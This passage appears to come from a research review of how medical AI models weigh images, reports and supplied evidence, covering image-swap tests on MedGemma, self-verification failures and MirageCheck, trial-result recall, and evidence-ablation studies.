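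An opposite-label swap avoids most of this, because the model still receives a real radiograph and there is no reason for a refusal. The swap also has a definite right answer, unlike a blank image. Its remaining weakness is that two patients differ in much more than one finding. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest editing a radiograph to remove only the finding, leaving the tubes, the patient's position and everything else unchanged.

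## MedGemma with both report and image: the report reduces the effect of a swap

In a hospital, a model that answers questions about a radiograph may also receive the radiologist's report, which can contain the answer. If the model's answer stays the same when the image changes, the model may be neglecting the image, or its reliance on the report may be reasonable.

In *Modalens*, Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues (2026) tested the version of MedGemma-27B that accepts both images and text. They replaced the radiograph while keeping the question and report fixed, then repeated the swap with no report, as in Lotfinia and colleagues' swaps. The model changed its answer on 4.26% of trials with the report and 20.94% without it.

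### Two sources with the same answer

The group used 3,199 cases from 293 MIMIC-CXR patients. Each case had a frontal radiograph, its report and a replacement radiograph. The model answered 14 questions per case, 13 about single findings and one about whether there was any acute finding, for a total of 44,786 trials.

*Information-Theoretic Decomposition for Multimodal Interaction Learning* (2026) divides the information two sources give about an answer into redundancy (found in both), uniqueness (found in only one) and synergy (available only from the two together). BRACE's labels require the report and the citation together. The report and image given to MedGemma are largely redundant, because the radiologist wrote the report from the image.

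The scoring also favours the report, since an automatic labeller derived the correct answers from the reports. MedGemma-27B had a balanced accuracy of 0.770 with the report alone, 0.665 with the image alone and 0.717 with both. The drop when the image is added to the report doesn't prove that the image misled the model, because any move away from the report counts as an error.

### Changed answers and changed scores

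| Prompt and readout | Changed with report (%) | Changed without report (%) | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to answer Yes or No; generated answer | 4.26 | 20.94 | 16.7 (15.6 to 17.7) |
| Original prompt; "yes" against "no" as first word | 4.70 | 17.07 | 12.4 (11.2 to 13.6) |
| Same as above, with the text before the image | 4.91 | 12.75 | 7.8 (6.9 to 8.8) |

The generated answer is a better measure than the original readout, which compares the probabilities of lowercase "yes" and "no". Those two probabilities add up to very little because the model normally starts its answer with a capital letter. The effect has the same direction in all three rows, but its size depends on the set-up.

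Whether the report reduces the effect of an image swap also depends on the finding. For pneumonia, the share of changed answers rose from 2.5% with the report to 33.2% without it. For support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, it fell from 11.0% to 1.4%. Without the report, the model answered "yes" to the support device question for nearly every radiograph, so swapping the image rarely changed the answer.

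A yes-or-no answer hides smaller effects of the image. The group therefore also measured a score,

m = log p(yes) − log p(no),

which is positive when the model favours "yes". If a swap lowers m from 3 to 1, the odds of "yes" fall from 20:1 to 2.7:1, but the answer stays the same.

The image still affects the model's output when the report is present, but much less than without it. Under the original prompt with the report, swapping the image moved the score by more than 0.5 on 32.2% of trials, although only 4.7% of answers changed. The average shift was 0.69 with the report, which changes the odds by a factor of about 2, and 2.31 without it, a factor of about 10.

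A shift in the score doesn't necessarily mean that MedGemma read the new image correctly. With the report present, the score moved by more than 0.5 about as often when the correct answer stayed the same (33.0% of trials) as when it changed. When the correct answer changed, the score moved in the right direction on 57.9% of trials with the report and 65.4% without it.

### Blocking access to the report

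MedGemma-27B has 62 layers. In each layer, each word's position can draw information from earlier positions, which is called attention. To find out at which layers the report takes effect, the group stopped the other text positions from drawing on the report's words from a chosen layer through the last. They then swapped the images as before, on 400 cases with one question each.

| Condition | Answers changed by the image swap |
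|---|---|
| Report available throughout | 6 of 400 (1.5%) |
| Report blocked from layer 0 | 31 (7.75%) |
| Report blocked from layer 20 | 49 (12.25%) |
| Report blocked from layer 22 | 56 (14.0%) |
| Report blocked from layer 28 | 8 (2.0%) |
| Report removed from the input | 48 (12.0%) |

Direct access to the report matters in the earlier layers but hardly at all from layer 28 onward. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues note that earlier layers may already have copied the report's content to other positions, so they do not conclude that the model stops using the report at that point. Blocking a single layer never raised the share above 2.5%, which is consistent with the information taking several routes through the model.

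Blocking the question and the answer instruction, rather than the report, also increased the changes, but only when the block began between layers 22 and 27. In that range, an answer might change because the model can no longer access the question. The group therefore limits its claim about the report to blocks that begin between layers 0 and 20.

A block from layer 0 changed fewer answers than a block from layer 20, even though it includes everything the later block does, so the percentages don't measure how much of the report's influence each block removed. The experiment also doesn't show whether the model's reliance on the report is reasonable, since a model that relied on it reasonably would also have to read it at some point.

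### When the right answer stays the same

In 3,180 of the 3,199 cases, the replacement image came from another study of the same patient, with a median gap of 141 days. The group preferred studies with different labels, but most findings were the same. The correct answer changed on only 9,347 trials, or 20.9%, so a perfect reader of the images would keep its answer on the other 79.1%.

The model's 20.94% without the report is close to that figure only by coincidence. Under the original prompt, the model without the report changed 14.9% of its answers when the correct answer changed and 17.7% when it didn't. With the report, the shares were 4.3% and 4.8%. By these labels, the model was no more likely to change its answer when it should have.

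This comparison is probably too harsh on the model, because the two groups contain different mixes of questions. Common findings such as support devices and lung opacity change more often between studies, and without the report, the model nearly always answers "yes" to questions about them. The labels also reflect the image imperfectly, since a radiologist may not mention a visible finding.

The group therefore ran a separate image classifier that had not been trained on these images or reports. Without the report, MedGemma-27B changed 37.4% of its answers when the classifier predicted that the finding had changed and 12.1% when it predicted no change. With the report, these figures fell to 7.2% and 4.4%.

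On the 396 trials where the classifier and the report labels both indicated a change, the model changed 51.0% of its answers without the report and about 6% with it. This is good evidence that the model can detect some real differences between the images and that the report largely suppresses their effect on its answers. But the classifier is too weak to establish which answers were right (its AUROC against the report labels was between 0.53 and 0.74 for single findings).

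### How much a sensible model should trust the report

A model can respond to an image and still be right to keep its answer. Take pleural effusion. Without the report, MedGemma-27B answered "yes" for 90.8% of radiographs labelled with an effusion and 42.8% of those without. An image that leads it to answer "no" should therefore multiply the odds of an effusion by

(1 − 0.908) / (1 − 0.428) = 0.16.

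Suppose the report makes an effusion 95% likely, which is odds of 19:1. The image lowers the odds to about 3:1, so "yes" is still the better answer. The image could change the answer to "no" only if the report made an effusion less than about 86% likely. With a reliable report and such weak image reading, we should expect few answers to change.

The score is harder to explain this way. If the report and the image were independent evidence about the effusion, then

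log odds given both = log odds given the report + log [p(image if effusion) / p(image if no effusion)].

The last term doesn't involve the report, so swapping the image should shift the log odds equally with and without it. But when the swap changed the effusion label, the score moved towards the new label by 3.94 on average without the report and by only 0.52 with it. The report therefore shifts the score and also shrinks the image's contribution.

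The smaller effect of a swap still doesn't prove that the model neglects the image. The report is presented to the model as an expert's reading of the same image, so the model might reasonably give its own reading less weight. An evaluator can distinguish this from neglect only by giving the model a reason to doubt the report or by making the report wrong.

Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues tested a version with one question per case, usually about a finding that the report's label marked as present, and warned MedGemma that the report might be wrong and might not describe the image. Swapping the image changed 1.50% of answers with the warning and 1.22% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the swap changed the correct answer, the model's answer matched the new image's label only 8.5% of the time, even with the warning.

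They also edited the report, with these results under the original prompt.

| Text supplied with the image | Changed by image swap (%) | Agreement with the original label, original image (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full report | 1.4 | 93.1 |
| Sentences about the finding removed | 11.6 | 74.3 |
| Sentences about the finding reversed | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| Unrelated prose of the same length | 8.2 | 79.9 |
| No report | 10.3 | 77.3 |

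Removing only the sentences about the finding had about the same effect as removing the whole report. This counts against the idea that the model stops responding to the image whenever a report is present. The model relies on the report specifically when the report contains the answer, which is sensible. But when the group reversed the meaning of those sentences, the model almost always followed them, even though it still had the patient's own radiograph.

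Without the report, the model's balanced accuracy on these questions was about 0.5 with the replacement images, no better than guessing. Relying less on the report would therefore have helped it little, so the results with the warning and the reversed report are not strong evidence that it neglects the image. The image does help on the full set of 14 questions, so a warning there would be more informative, but the group reports the warning test only for the single-question version.

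The model could point out a conflict between the image and the report even if it can't resolve it, but it didn't do so when the group allowed "Uncertain" as an answer. With the report, it chose "Uncertain" in 1.5% of cases, equally often whether or not the image belonged to the report. Bui, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), in *Loud or Silent?*, call a wrong prediction silent if it lies far from the decision threshold, because a monitor that flags borderline cases would miss it. A wrong answer taken from a mismatched report can be silent in this sense.

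### Swapping the report instead of the image

A more decisive test keeps the image and changes the report. The correct answer about the image stays the same, so a model that follows the new report gets it wrong.

In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) swapped the report and the image separately on 1,000 MIMIC-CXR cases, half normal and half abnormal. The replacement always came from a patient with the opposite label. With the wrong report, the accuracy of the smaller MedGemma-4B fell from 76% to 28%. With the wrong image, it fell only to 72%, counting the original label as correct, so the model mostly followed the report.

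GPT-5 is a more telling case because it was better at reading the images. It scored 67% from the image alone but 18% when it was also given the wrong report, although it could have scored about 67% by ignoring the report. Telling the models to prioritize the image made no meaningful difference to their results. But the labels again came from reports, so some of the "wrong" reports may have described the image better than the labels did.

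*MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) avoided much of this problem by having a radiologist confirm the finding on each of 240 radiographs, who overrode the report-derived label in 26 cases (10.8%). For each case, the radiologist rewrote a preliminary note to suggest a different finding, leaving details such as location and severity unchanged. Ten models then had to choose from 12 labels.

The rewritten note overturned an average of 78.1% of the answers each model had got right from the image alone, and 85.3% of the new answers were the finding the note suggested. But the models had been right on only 8.3% to 35.8% of the images, and guessing would give 8.3%. Some of the overturned answers were surely lucky guesses, which a model should give up when a clinical note contradicts them.

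In a follow-up, Lee and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 with the misleading note on the 73 cases it had originally got right from the image. It got 56 wrong under the standard prompt. Naming the image as the primary evidence hardly helped, but telling the model to prefer the image if it disagreed with the note reduced the wrong answers to 30. The model could therefore answer many of these cases correctly with the note present, so inability to read the image doesn't explain all of its errors. The researchers didn't repeat the test with accurate notes, so the instruction may also have made the model ignore useful ones.

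An experiment that combines these controls is still missing for MedGemma-27B. The evaluator would take radiographs with findings confirmed by radiologists, keep those that the model reads correctly and consistently without a report, and pair each with an accurate report and a reversed one. The evaluator would then tell the model how often the reports are wrong, to test whether it relies on them less when it should.

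Another option is to test whether a model can tell if the report and the image agree, which requires both. In *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports*, Cheng, Wen and Lu (2026) did this by pairing each of two reports with each of two sets of image scores from a classifier, much as Schuster and colleagues crossed claims with evidence. A checker that uses only one source gets exactly half right. A small language model scored 52.7% before training on this task and 98.5% after it. However, the model received the classifier's scores instead of the radiograph, so the result shows that a model can learn to compare a report with those scores, but not whether it could do so with the image itself.

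## Models that check their own answers to medical image questions

Developers often have a model check its own answers to questions about medical images. The model first answers the question, then judges that answer in a fresh conversation that contains only the image, the question and the answer. In this second role, the model is a clinical verifier. The answer is the claim, and the image is again both the evidence and the case.

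Having a model check its own answers is attractive because checking is often easier than solving. For example, substituting a proposed solution into an equation shows whether it is correct. Answers about images usually have no such simple test. To check that a lesion is in the left lung, the model has to find the lesion again, and it may make the same mistake again.

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how well models check their own answers to medical image questions. They published the study in May and revised it heavily in November, with new tests and a more cautious explanation.

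### Wrong answers accepted, right answers rejected

The November version covers six small open-weight models and five public sets of medical image questions (VQA-RAD, SLAKE, PathVQA, PMC-VQA and MedXpert-QA), which makes 30 combinations. Each model answered the questions and then judged its own answers. A language model marked each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the reference answer, which the verifiers never received.

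On average, the verifiers accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers and rejected 18.6% of the right ones. The paper doesn't give the second figure, but it follows from the published balanced accuracy.

| Model | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Right answers rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 46.4 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 56.5 | 29.7 |
| Lingshu-7B | 66.8 | 19.8 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 77.4 | 16.9 |
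| Gemma-4-E4B | 86.9 | 6.7 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 91.9 | 2.8 |

The models that accept fewer wrong answers also reject more right ones, so they differ mostly in how lenient they are. None is good at telling right answers from wrong ones. On average, a verifier accepts 81.4% of right answers and 71.0% of wrong ones. If half of a model's answers are right, an accepted answer has a 53% chance of being right, compared with 50% without the check, so the extra step is hardly worthwhile.

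Jin and colleagues call this pattern of frequent errors and a tendency to accept answers the "verification mirage". The verifiers were wrong 48.5% of the time, and in 27 of the 30 combinations they accepted wrong answers at a higher rate than they rejected right ones.

Leniency is only part of the explanation. In a further test, every model judged the wrong answers of all six models without being told which model had written them. After adjustment for how lenient each verifier was and how easily each model's errors passed, the odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when a verifier judged its own error. Some of this reflects the models' general tendency to accept their own answers, right or wrong. That tendency was on average 7.1 points stronger for wrong answers (95% interval 2.2 to 12.0), but the difference was clear in only three of the six models.

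### Replacing the image with its nearest neighbour

The verifiers may judge the wording of the answer and neglect the image. Jin and colleagues tested this by swapping the image.

1. They sampled 3,000 answers across the 30 combinations, about half of them right.
2. They kept the answers that the verifier accepted with the original image.
3. They replaced each image with the most similar other image from the same dataset and the same type of question. To measure similarity they used BiomedCLIP, a model that turns medical images into lists of numbers that software can compare. For 17 of the 3,000 answers there was no suitable image of the same type, so they searched the whole dataset.
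4. They ran the verifier again with everything else unchanged and counted the answers it still accepted.

| Proposed answer | Accepted with original image | Still accepted with new image | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1,218 | 970 | 79.6% |
| Wrong | 1,055 | 784 | 74.3% |

The difference is small, at 5.3 points (95% interval 0.8 to 9.9). The paper's main text gives lower shares, perhaps because it averages over the 30 combinations instead of pooling the answers, but the difference is still small, with 70.4% for right answers and 66.4% for wrong ones.

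Swapping the image overturned between a fifth and a quarter of the verifiers' acceptances, so the image does affect the verdicts. But it overturned wrong acceptances only slightly more often than right ones. Jin and colleagues conclude that the verifiers' dependence on the image is "only weakly selective".

They explicitly decline to conclude that the verifiers ignore the image, although about three quarters of the wrong acceptances remained after the image was replaced with its nearest neighbour. The neighbour may show the same finding as the original, in which case the verifier should accept the answer both times. Lotfinia and colleagues avoided this problem on chest radiographs by swapping in an image with the opposite label.

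Similarity scores can't show whether two medical images have the same correct answer. In every image pair that Zafar and colleagues used to train CORAL, the two images had different correct answers, yet the pairs' average similarity was 0.967 out of a maximum of 1 (measured with a general-purpose image encoder instead of BiomedCLIP).

A right answer about the original image may be wrong about the new one, in which case a good verifier should withdraw its acceptance. So neither percentage in the table has an ideal value, and a small difference between them is weak evidence of poor judgement. Better evidence is that, before the swap, the verifiers accepted 81% of right answers and 71% of wrong ones.

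PMC-VQA is the clearest example. After the image swap, the verifier still accepted only 38.3% of the right answers it had accepted before, and 35.3% of the wrong ones. The image had a large effect on the verdicts, but the effect was nearly the same whether the answer was right or wrong.

The May version had offered a bolder explanation, the "lazy verifier", in which a model approves answers without re-examining the image. Two measures of the image's influence on a model's internal computation were lower when the models checked an answer than when they produced one. The paper described this evidence as correlational, and part of the difference may come from the extra text in a checking prompt. Raiaan and Fahad (2026) repeated the explanation in August in *EVADE*, taking their own model's overconfident self-checks as a sign of it. Overconfidence can't show this, since a model can use the image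 and still be confidently wrong.

### Depending on the image without telling right from wrong

Suppose a model mistakes a skin fold on a chest radiograph for the edge of a collapsed lung and answers "pneumothorax". When it checks the answer, the fold misleads it again, and it accepts the answer. If the radiograph were swapped for one without a skin fold, the model would reject the answer, so its verdict depends on the image even though it is wrong.

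Dependence and discrimination are separate properties. A verifier depends on the image if changing the image changes its verdicts. It discriminates if it accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. The invented counts below show all four combinations. Each verifier judges 100 right and 100 wrong answers, then judges the same 200 answers with new images that make them all wrong.

| Verifier | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted with new images (originally right / originally wrong) | Depends on image? | Discriminates? |
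|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | 80 / 80 | no | no |
| B | 80 | 80 | 30 / 30 | yes | no |
| C | 90 | 10 | 90 / 10 | no | yes |
| D | 90 | 10 | 10 / 10 | yes | yes |

Verifier B passes any test that measures only whether the image affects its verdicts, but those verdicts are useless. Verifier C might just reject rare diagnoses. That works on the original images, but when the images change, it still accepts 100 answers, all of which are now false.

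The six real models are closest to B, and Phi-4-Multimodal is an especially clear example. For each of 255 answers it had accepted, Jin and colleagues asked it to judge a rival answer to the same question. It accepted both answers in 187 of the 255 pairs, including 63 of the 68 pairs in which one answer was "yes" and the other "no".

Hiding the proposed answer doesn't help much either, though seeing it may well sway the verifier. When the models answered the questions again from scratch, they corrected only 125 of 1,503 wrong answers. In 1,138 cases, the new answer repeated the error or was compatible with it.

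### Supplying the relevant part of the image

Even with the right image, the verifiers may rely on the wrong part of it. SLAKE includes boxes around the relevant structures, so Jin and colleagues could supply the location. They found 194 eligible model-question pairs, drawn from 42 images. In one run they marked the region on the image, and in another they cropped the image to it.

| Change to the image | Acceptance of wrong answers (points) | Acceptance of right answers (points) | Change in discrimination (95% interval) |
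|---|---|---|---|
| Region marked | −7.6 | −6.3 | +1.3 (−8.0 to 11.0) |
| Cropped to region | −13.7 | −23.8 | −10.1 (−24.9 to 4.3) |

The change in discrimination is the change for right answers minus the change for wrong ones. Marking and cropping both made the verifiers stricter, but neither clearly improved their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (p = 0.789 for marking and 0.355 for cropping).

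This sample is too small to show that the region makes no difference. The percentages are based on 131 wrong answers and 63 right ones. With marking, the verifier accepted 10 fewer wrong answers and 4 fewer right ones. Accepting one more right answer would have raised the acceptance rate for right answers by 1.6 points.

About half of scientific papers wrongly report non-significant results as evidence of no effect, according to *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025). A high p-value can't support that conclusion, because its calculation assumes that there is no effect. Halsey recommends deciding in advance on the smallest effect that would matter, then checking whether the confidence interval excludes effects of that size.

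The interval for marking is wide enough to include both an 11-point improvement and an 8-point decline. Across the whole study, the verifiers accepted right answers only 10.4 points more often than wrong ones, so that improvement would about double the gap and that decline would remove most of it. The results are evidence against a large benefit, especially from cropping, but the paper's summary that better access to the image is "insufficient" is firmer than these 194 pairs support. Cropping also removes context. A verifier can't easily judge whether a heart is enlarged without the rest of the chest, which may explain why acceptance of right answers fell so far.

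Raiaan and Fahad found something similar with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When confidence in an answer is low, their system has the model choose the most relevant region, then answer again with that region enlarged. On 167 SLAKE questions, the chosen regions overlapped the annotated ones much better than random crops did (0.306 against 0.128, where 1 is a perfect match). Yet random crops gave about the same calibration error, a measure of how far confidence departs from accuracy (0.275 against 0.282). An overlap of 0.306 is still poor, so more accurate regions might have lowered the error more.

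In another experiment, Jin and colleagues supplied the deciding fact in words. They used 40 SLAKE images, each with a single box, and proposed answers about the box's position, such as its centre being left of the image's midpoint. For left-right questions, five verifiers judged the answers with no extra fact, with the box's vertical position (true but unhelpful) or with its horizontal position. For above-below questions, the vertical position was the deciding fact and the horizontal position was the unhelpful one.

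The verifiers gave a correct verdict in 48.3% of attempts with no extra fact, 44.3% with the unhelpful coordinate and 57.3% with the helpful one. The group concludes that additional true information helped only when it bore on the question. The helpful coordinate settles the question without the image, but even with it the verifiers did little better than a coin toss, so missing evidence can't be their only problem.

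### MirageCheck: a test that separates two answers

The group's proposed fix, MirageCheck, rechecks only the answers that the verifier has accepted. It replaces the general question "is this answer correct?" with a narrower one about the image, and uses the same model throughout, with no further training.

First, the model answers the original question again without seeing the proposed answer, to produce a rival. In the Contrast stage, the model receives both answers without the image and writes a neutral question that would distinguish them. For the skin fold, a good question would be whether lung markings continue beyond the line, because they continue past a fold but not past the edge of a collapsed lung. In the Measure stage, the model answers this question from the image without seeing either original answer. In the Bind stage, it receives the recorded observation and the two answers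 in random order, and picks the answer the observation supports. If it picks the rival, MirageCheck withdraws the acceptance.

The comparison below includes SGV (self-grounded verification), the best of the earlier methods the group tested. The figures are averages over the six models and five datasets, and the rejection rates are again calculated from the balanced accuracy.

| Method | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Right answers rejected (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
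|---|---|---|---|
| Plain verifier | 71.0 | 18.6 | 55.2 |
| SGV | 59.4 | 26.1 | 57.3 |
| MirageCheck | 44.8 | 35.5 | 59.8 |

MirageCheck accepts far fewer wrong answers, but much of the improvement comes from accepting fewer answers of any kind. It rejects more than a third of the right ones. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers does grow, from 10.4 to 19.7 points, but MirageCheck is still a poor safety check. If half of a model's answers are right, an accepted answer has a 59% chance of being right, up from 53%.

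Stricter rejection alone can't produce this gain. On PMC-VQA, MirageCheck raised balanced accuracy from 56.4% to 64.2%, while withdrawing acceptances at random lowered it to 55.3%. The paper describes the two as matched, but the random control seems to have withdrawn far fewer acceptances. The conclusion still holds, because random withdrawal removes the same proportion of right and wrong acceptances, so it can only narrow the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers.

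MirageCheck needs about nine model calls per answer, but the extra calls don't explain its lower acceptance of wrong answers. On a subset of questions, a majority vote over nine plain verdicts accepted 76.0% of wrong answers, compared with 55.8% for MirageCheck. Hiding the two answers during the Measure stage also seems to help a little. Revealing them on PathVQA raised acceptance of wrong answers by 3.0 points (95% interval 0.6 to 5.6).

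MirageCheck accepted wrong answers less often than SGV in 29 of the 30 combinations, but its balanced accuracy was lower in six, five of them on MedXpert-QA.

A false acceptance can do more damage when a system reuses the verdict. Jin and colleagues also had the model revise its answer after each verdict, for up to five rounds. With the plain verifier, 87.7% of the initially wrong answers received at least one false acceptance. MirageCheck reduced this to 42.7%, although the rate rose for MedGemma-1.5-4B on three of the five datasets. Final accuracy improved much less, from 38.6% to 41.3%. Withdrawing approval from a wrong answer gives the model another attempt, but it still has to find the right answer in the same image.

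## Clinical trial reports: removing the text, reversing the result and repeating the evidence

A language model may have read a published trial during training, so it can sometimes answer a question about that trial without using the evidence it receives. One trial also often leads to several papers, and a model that counts papers instead of trials overstates the evidence. Two studies from 2026 test for these problems. In both, the model receives only a claim and the evidence for it, and no patient is involved.

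### Taking the abstract away

In *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification* (July 2026), Windisch, Koechli and colleagues asked three models whether 250 cancer trials had met their primary endpoint, the main outcome a trial sets out to test. Each trial compared two groups of patients and appeared in one of seven major journals between 2005 and 2023. Of the 250 trials, 146 had met their endpoint, so a model that always answered "positive" would be right 58.4% of the time.

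The models received each trial in five versions and could reply only "positive" or "negative". One version contained only the DOI (digital object identifier), a string that permanently identifies a paper. In two others, the group had edited the abstract to reverse the result, making the abstract wrong-state evidence. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Input | Counted as correct | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
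|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title and abstract | real result | 96 | 96 | 97 |
| Title only | real result | 82 | 88 | 79 |
| DOI only | real result | 67 | 63 | 63 |
| Title and reversed abstract | reversed result | 99 | 98 | 96 |
| Title, reversed abstract and real DOI | reversed result | 99 | 97 | 95 |

The scores of 79% to 88% for titles alone are surprisingly high. Few titles announce the result, since the group had to edit only 13 of the 250 when it reversed the results. If all 13 announced a failure, a model that answered "negative" to those and "positive" to everything else would be right on 159 trials, or 63.6%.

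The rest must come from subtler hints or from recall. A title usually names the drug, the disease and the comparison, and an oncologist who had never read the paper could often guess the outcome from those. A model trained on the paper might instead recall the result.

Giving a model only the DOI helps to separate these explanations, because the DOI contains almost nothing about the treatment. The model can't guess from the drug's name, but it could still recall a paper it had memorised along with its DOI. With the DOI alone, accuracy fell to between 63% and 67%. For Gemini and Claude, the 95% interval (57% to 69%) includes 58.4%, the accuracy of always answering "positive".

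That comparison slightly understates how much the DOI helps, because the models did not always answer "positive". Their balanced accuracy was between 63% and 66%, where guessing would give 50%, so the DOI does help them predict the result. But a DOI often reveals the journal and sometimes the year, and some journals may publish more successful trials than others. To distinguish the use of these clues from recall of the trial, Windisch and colleagues suggest swapping DOIs between trials, or inventing DOIs with the same prefix and year. They have not yet run either control.

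The drop from titles to DOIs doesn't measure how much the titles hint at the results either. People discuss trials by name far more often than by DOI, so a model may recall a result when given the title but not when given the DOI.

### Asking a model to name the trial

A more direct test for recall is to ask the model to identify the trial. Fezzi (2026) did this in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, with 675 late-stage cancer trials from the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov. The models received each trial's design, including the condition, treatments, endpoints and eligibility criteria, but not its title, registry number or enrolment. Claude Opus 5.5 returned the exact eight-digit registry number for 69% of the trials, GPT-5.5 for 63%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 46% and Gemini 3.6 Flash for 43%. Nobody could work out the number from the design, so the models must have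 recalled it. Asking the models whether they recognised a trial was useless by comparison, since each answered yes for at least 89% of the trials.

These models are newer than the ones Windisch and colleagues tested, and Fezzi mainly asked whether a trial ran to completion, not whether it succeeded. The percentages therefore don't apply to Windisch's results, but they make it very plausible that recall explains much of the accuracy with titles alone.

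Fezzi also found a hint in the registry's enrolment figure. For a stopped trial, this figure is the number of patients enrolled before the stop, which is easy to overlook because it looks like part of the trial's design. The median stopped trial had enrolled 47% of its planned number, and the median completed trial 102%. The ratio of actual to planned enrolment alone predicted completion with an AUROC of 0.755. An evaluator who wants to remove every hint has to check when each piece of the input was written, as well as what it appears to describe.

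To rule out recall, Windisch and colleagues recommend that future work use trials that ended after the model's training data did. The choice of date matters, because Claude Opus 5.5 named 66% of trials whose results reached the registry in 2025 or later. All of these trials had finished collecting data for their main outcome by December 2025, before the model's training data ended in June 2026.

Fezzi therefore collected 136 trials whose status became final after GPT-5.5's cutoff of 1 December 2025. GPT-5.5's AUROC was 0.647 on these trials, compared with 0.844 on the original set without enrolment figures. It may have scored lower because it could not recall the outcomes of the new trials, but these trials may also be harder to predict.

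Recall doesn't seem to explain why Claude Opus 5.5 did better than GPT-5.5. Claude's AUROC was just 0.010 higher on 93 trials whose outcomes only Claude could have seen, but 0.237 higher on 43 trials whose outcomes neither model could have seen. If recall explained the lead, it would be larger on the first group. Only 9 of the 43 trials had stopped, so the size of the lead on that group is very uncertain.

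### Reversing the result

A model can recall a trial's result and still base its answer on the abstract. A test can show which of the two determines the answer only if the abstract contradicts what the model recalls.

Windisch and colleagues created the conflict by making small edits to the sentences about the primary endpoint, such as changing whether a difference was statistically significant. They had to change the results and conclusions in every abstract, but left 237 titles unchanged. Those titles still identified the trial and contained whatever had made the models 79% to 88% accurate, which now favoured the wrong answer. The models nonetheless gave the answer in the edited text for 96% to 99% of trials.

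These figures differ slightly from the share of answers that changed, because a model that misread the original abstract could give the same answer for the reversed one and be marked right. Claude Opus 4.5 was right on 97% of the original abstracts and 96% of the reversed ones, so at least about 93% of its answers must have changed.

Adding the real DOI to the reversed abstract had little effect. The models' remaining errors were mostly on failed trials rewritten as successes. Without the DOI, Claude accepted 92% of these as successes and Gemini 96%; with it, they accepted 90% and 92%. There were only 104 such trials, so the differences amount to about two and four answers. They are consistent with the DOI sometimes prompting recall, but chance could easily produce them.

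The test was also rather easy. GPT-5.2 and Gemini scored higher on the edited abstracts than on the real ones, probably because the edits made the outcome more explicit. None of the five versions edits the abstract as heavily but keeps the original result, so it's hard to tell how much the editing itself affected the answers.

Models follow text less reliably when it is less explicit. In *HealthContradict*, Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2026) gave models yes-or-no health questions with real web pages that averaged more than 2,000 words. GPT-4o was right 77.5% of the time without a page and 97.5% with a correct page. With an incorrect page, it gave the right answer 64.5% of the time, although the prompt told it to answer from the page. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 80.2% without a page to 42.3% with an incorrect one.

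The type of question probably matters as much as the length of the text. An abstract is the obvious source for whether its trial met its endpoint, but a single web page can't settle whether coffee helps people lose weight. A model that answers the coffee question from prior knowledge doesn't follow the prompt, but it may give better advice.

### Removing only the cited sentences

Evidence can also be removed one piece at a time. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) had models judge a claim and cite the sentences that decided it. They then deleted the cited sentences and asked again, repeating this for four rounds with the newly cited sentences each time. If nothing else in the text settles the claim, the correct answer after a deletion should become "not enough information".

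Deng and colleagues tested four older models on SciFact, a set of scientific claims paired with research abstracts. After the first deletion, the models kept between 24% and 52% of their original accuracy, which means they often repeated a verdict after losing the sentences they had cited for it. The researchers attribute this mainly to knowledge from training.

After four rounds of deletion on SciFact, the models kept no more than 7% of their accuracy. Deleting sentences from a prompt doesn't remove anything a model learned in training, so the accuracy they kept in earlier rounds probably came largely from other sentences that supported the same claim, rather than from prior knowledge. Abstracts often give a finding in the results and again in the conclusion. On FEVER, whose claims concern well-known people and things, Llama-3.1-8B still kept 32% of its accuracy after four rounds and GPT-4o-mini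 kept 22%, so prior knowledge is a better explanation there.

Training can largely remove the habit, but ordinary fine-tuning on claims with their evidence made it worse. After that fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B kept 90% of its SciFact accuracy after the first deletion. It kept only 8% when Deng and colleagues added training examples that lacked the deciding sentences and were labelled "not enough information". Accuracy with the evidence intact was about the same either way (90.0% and 89.4%). BRACE's contradicted examples had a similar effect on the use of the patient's report.

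### When following the text is dangerous

A model that always follows the supplied text would pass every reversal test, but that isn't always what a doctor or patient needs. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) replaced the treatment in real questions about trial results, and in the evidence supplied with them, with a made-up word, an unrelated drug, an everyday object or a toxic substance. The nine models mostly answered as if the trials were genuine, even when the supposed treatment was a toxic dose of cocaine. Even with a prompt that encouraged scepticism, replacing the real treatment raised each model's share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points on average.

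A verifier that only judges whether a text supports a claim should accept the claim in such a case because the text supports it, but a system that recommends treatments should not accept it. The evaluator therefore has to decide which task the model is doing before scoring its answers. Mo and colleagues don't propose a general rule for making this decision.

### A second paper from the same trial

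STRIVE was a trial of erenumab, a drug that prevents migraine. Its main report supports the claim that erenumab reduces how often migraines occur. A later paper also supports the claim, but it reanalyses data from the same patients. The report of ARISE, a separate trial, supports the claim with evidence from other patients.

Krishna, Harit and colleagues used this example in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (October 2026). Their test has 14 "families", each with a fixed medical claim, some initial evidence and several possible additions to that evidence. They gave each model two separate tasks.

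- In the recognition task, the model receives two additions and chooses the one that comes from an independent study. It answers five times with the additions in each order, for ten answers in all.
- In the aggregation task, the model receives the initial evidence with one addition and judges the combined support for the claim. Its answer includes a field for whether there is independent corroboration. The model does this five times, without access to its recognition answers.

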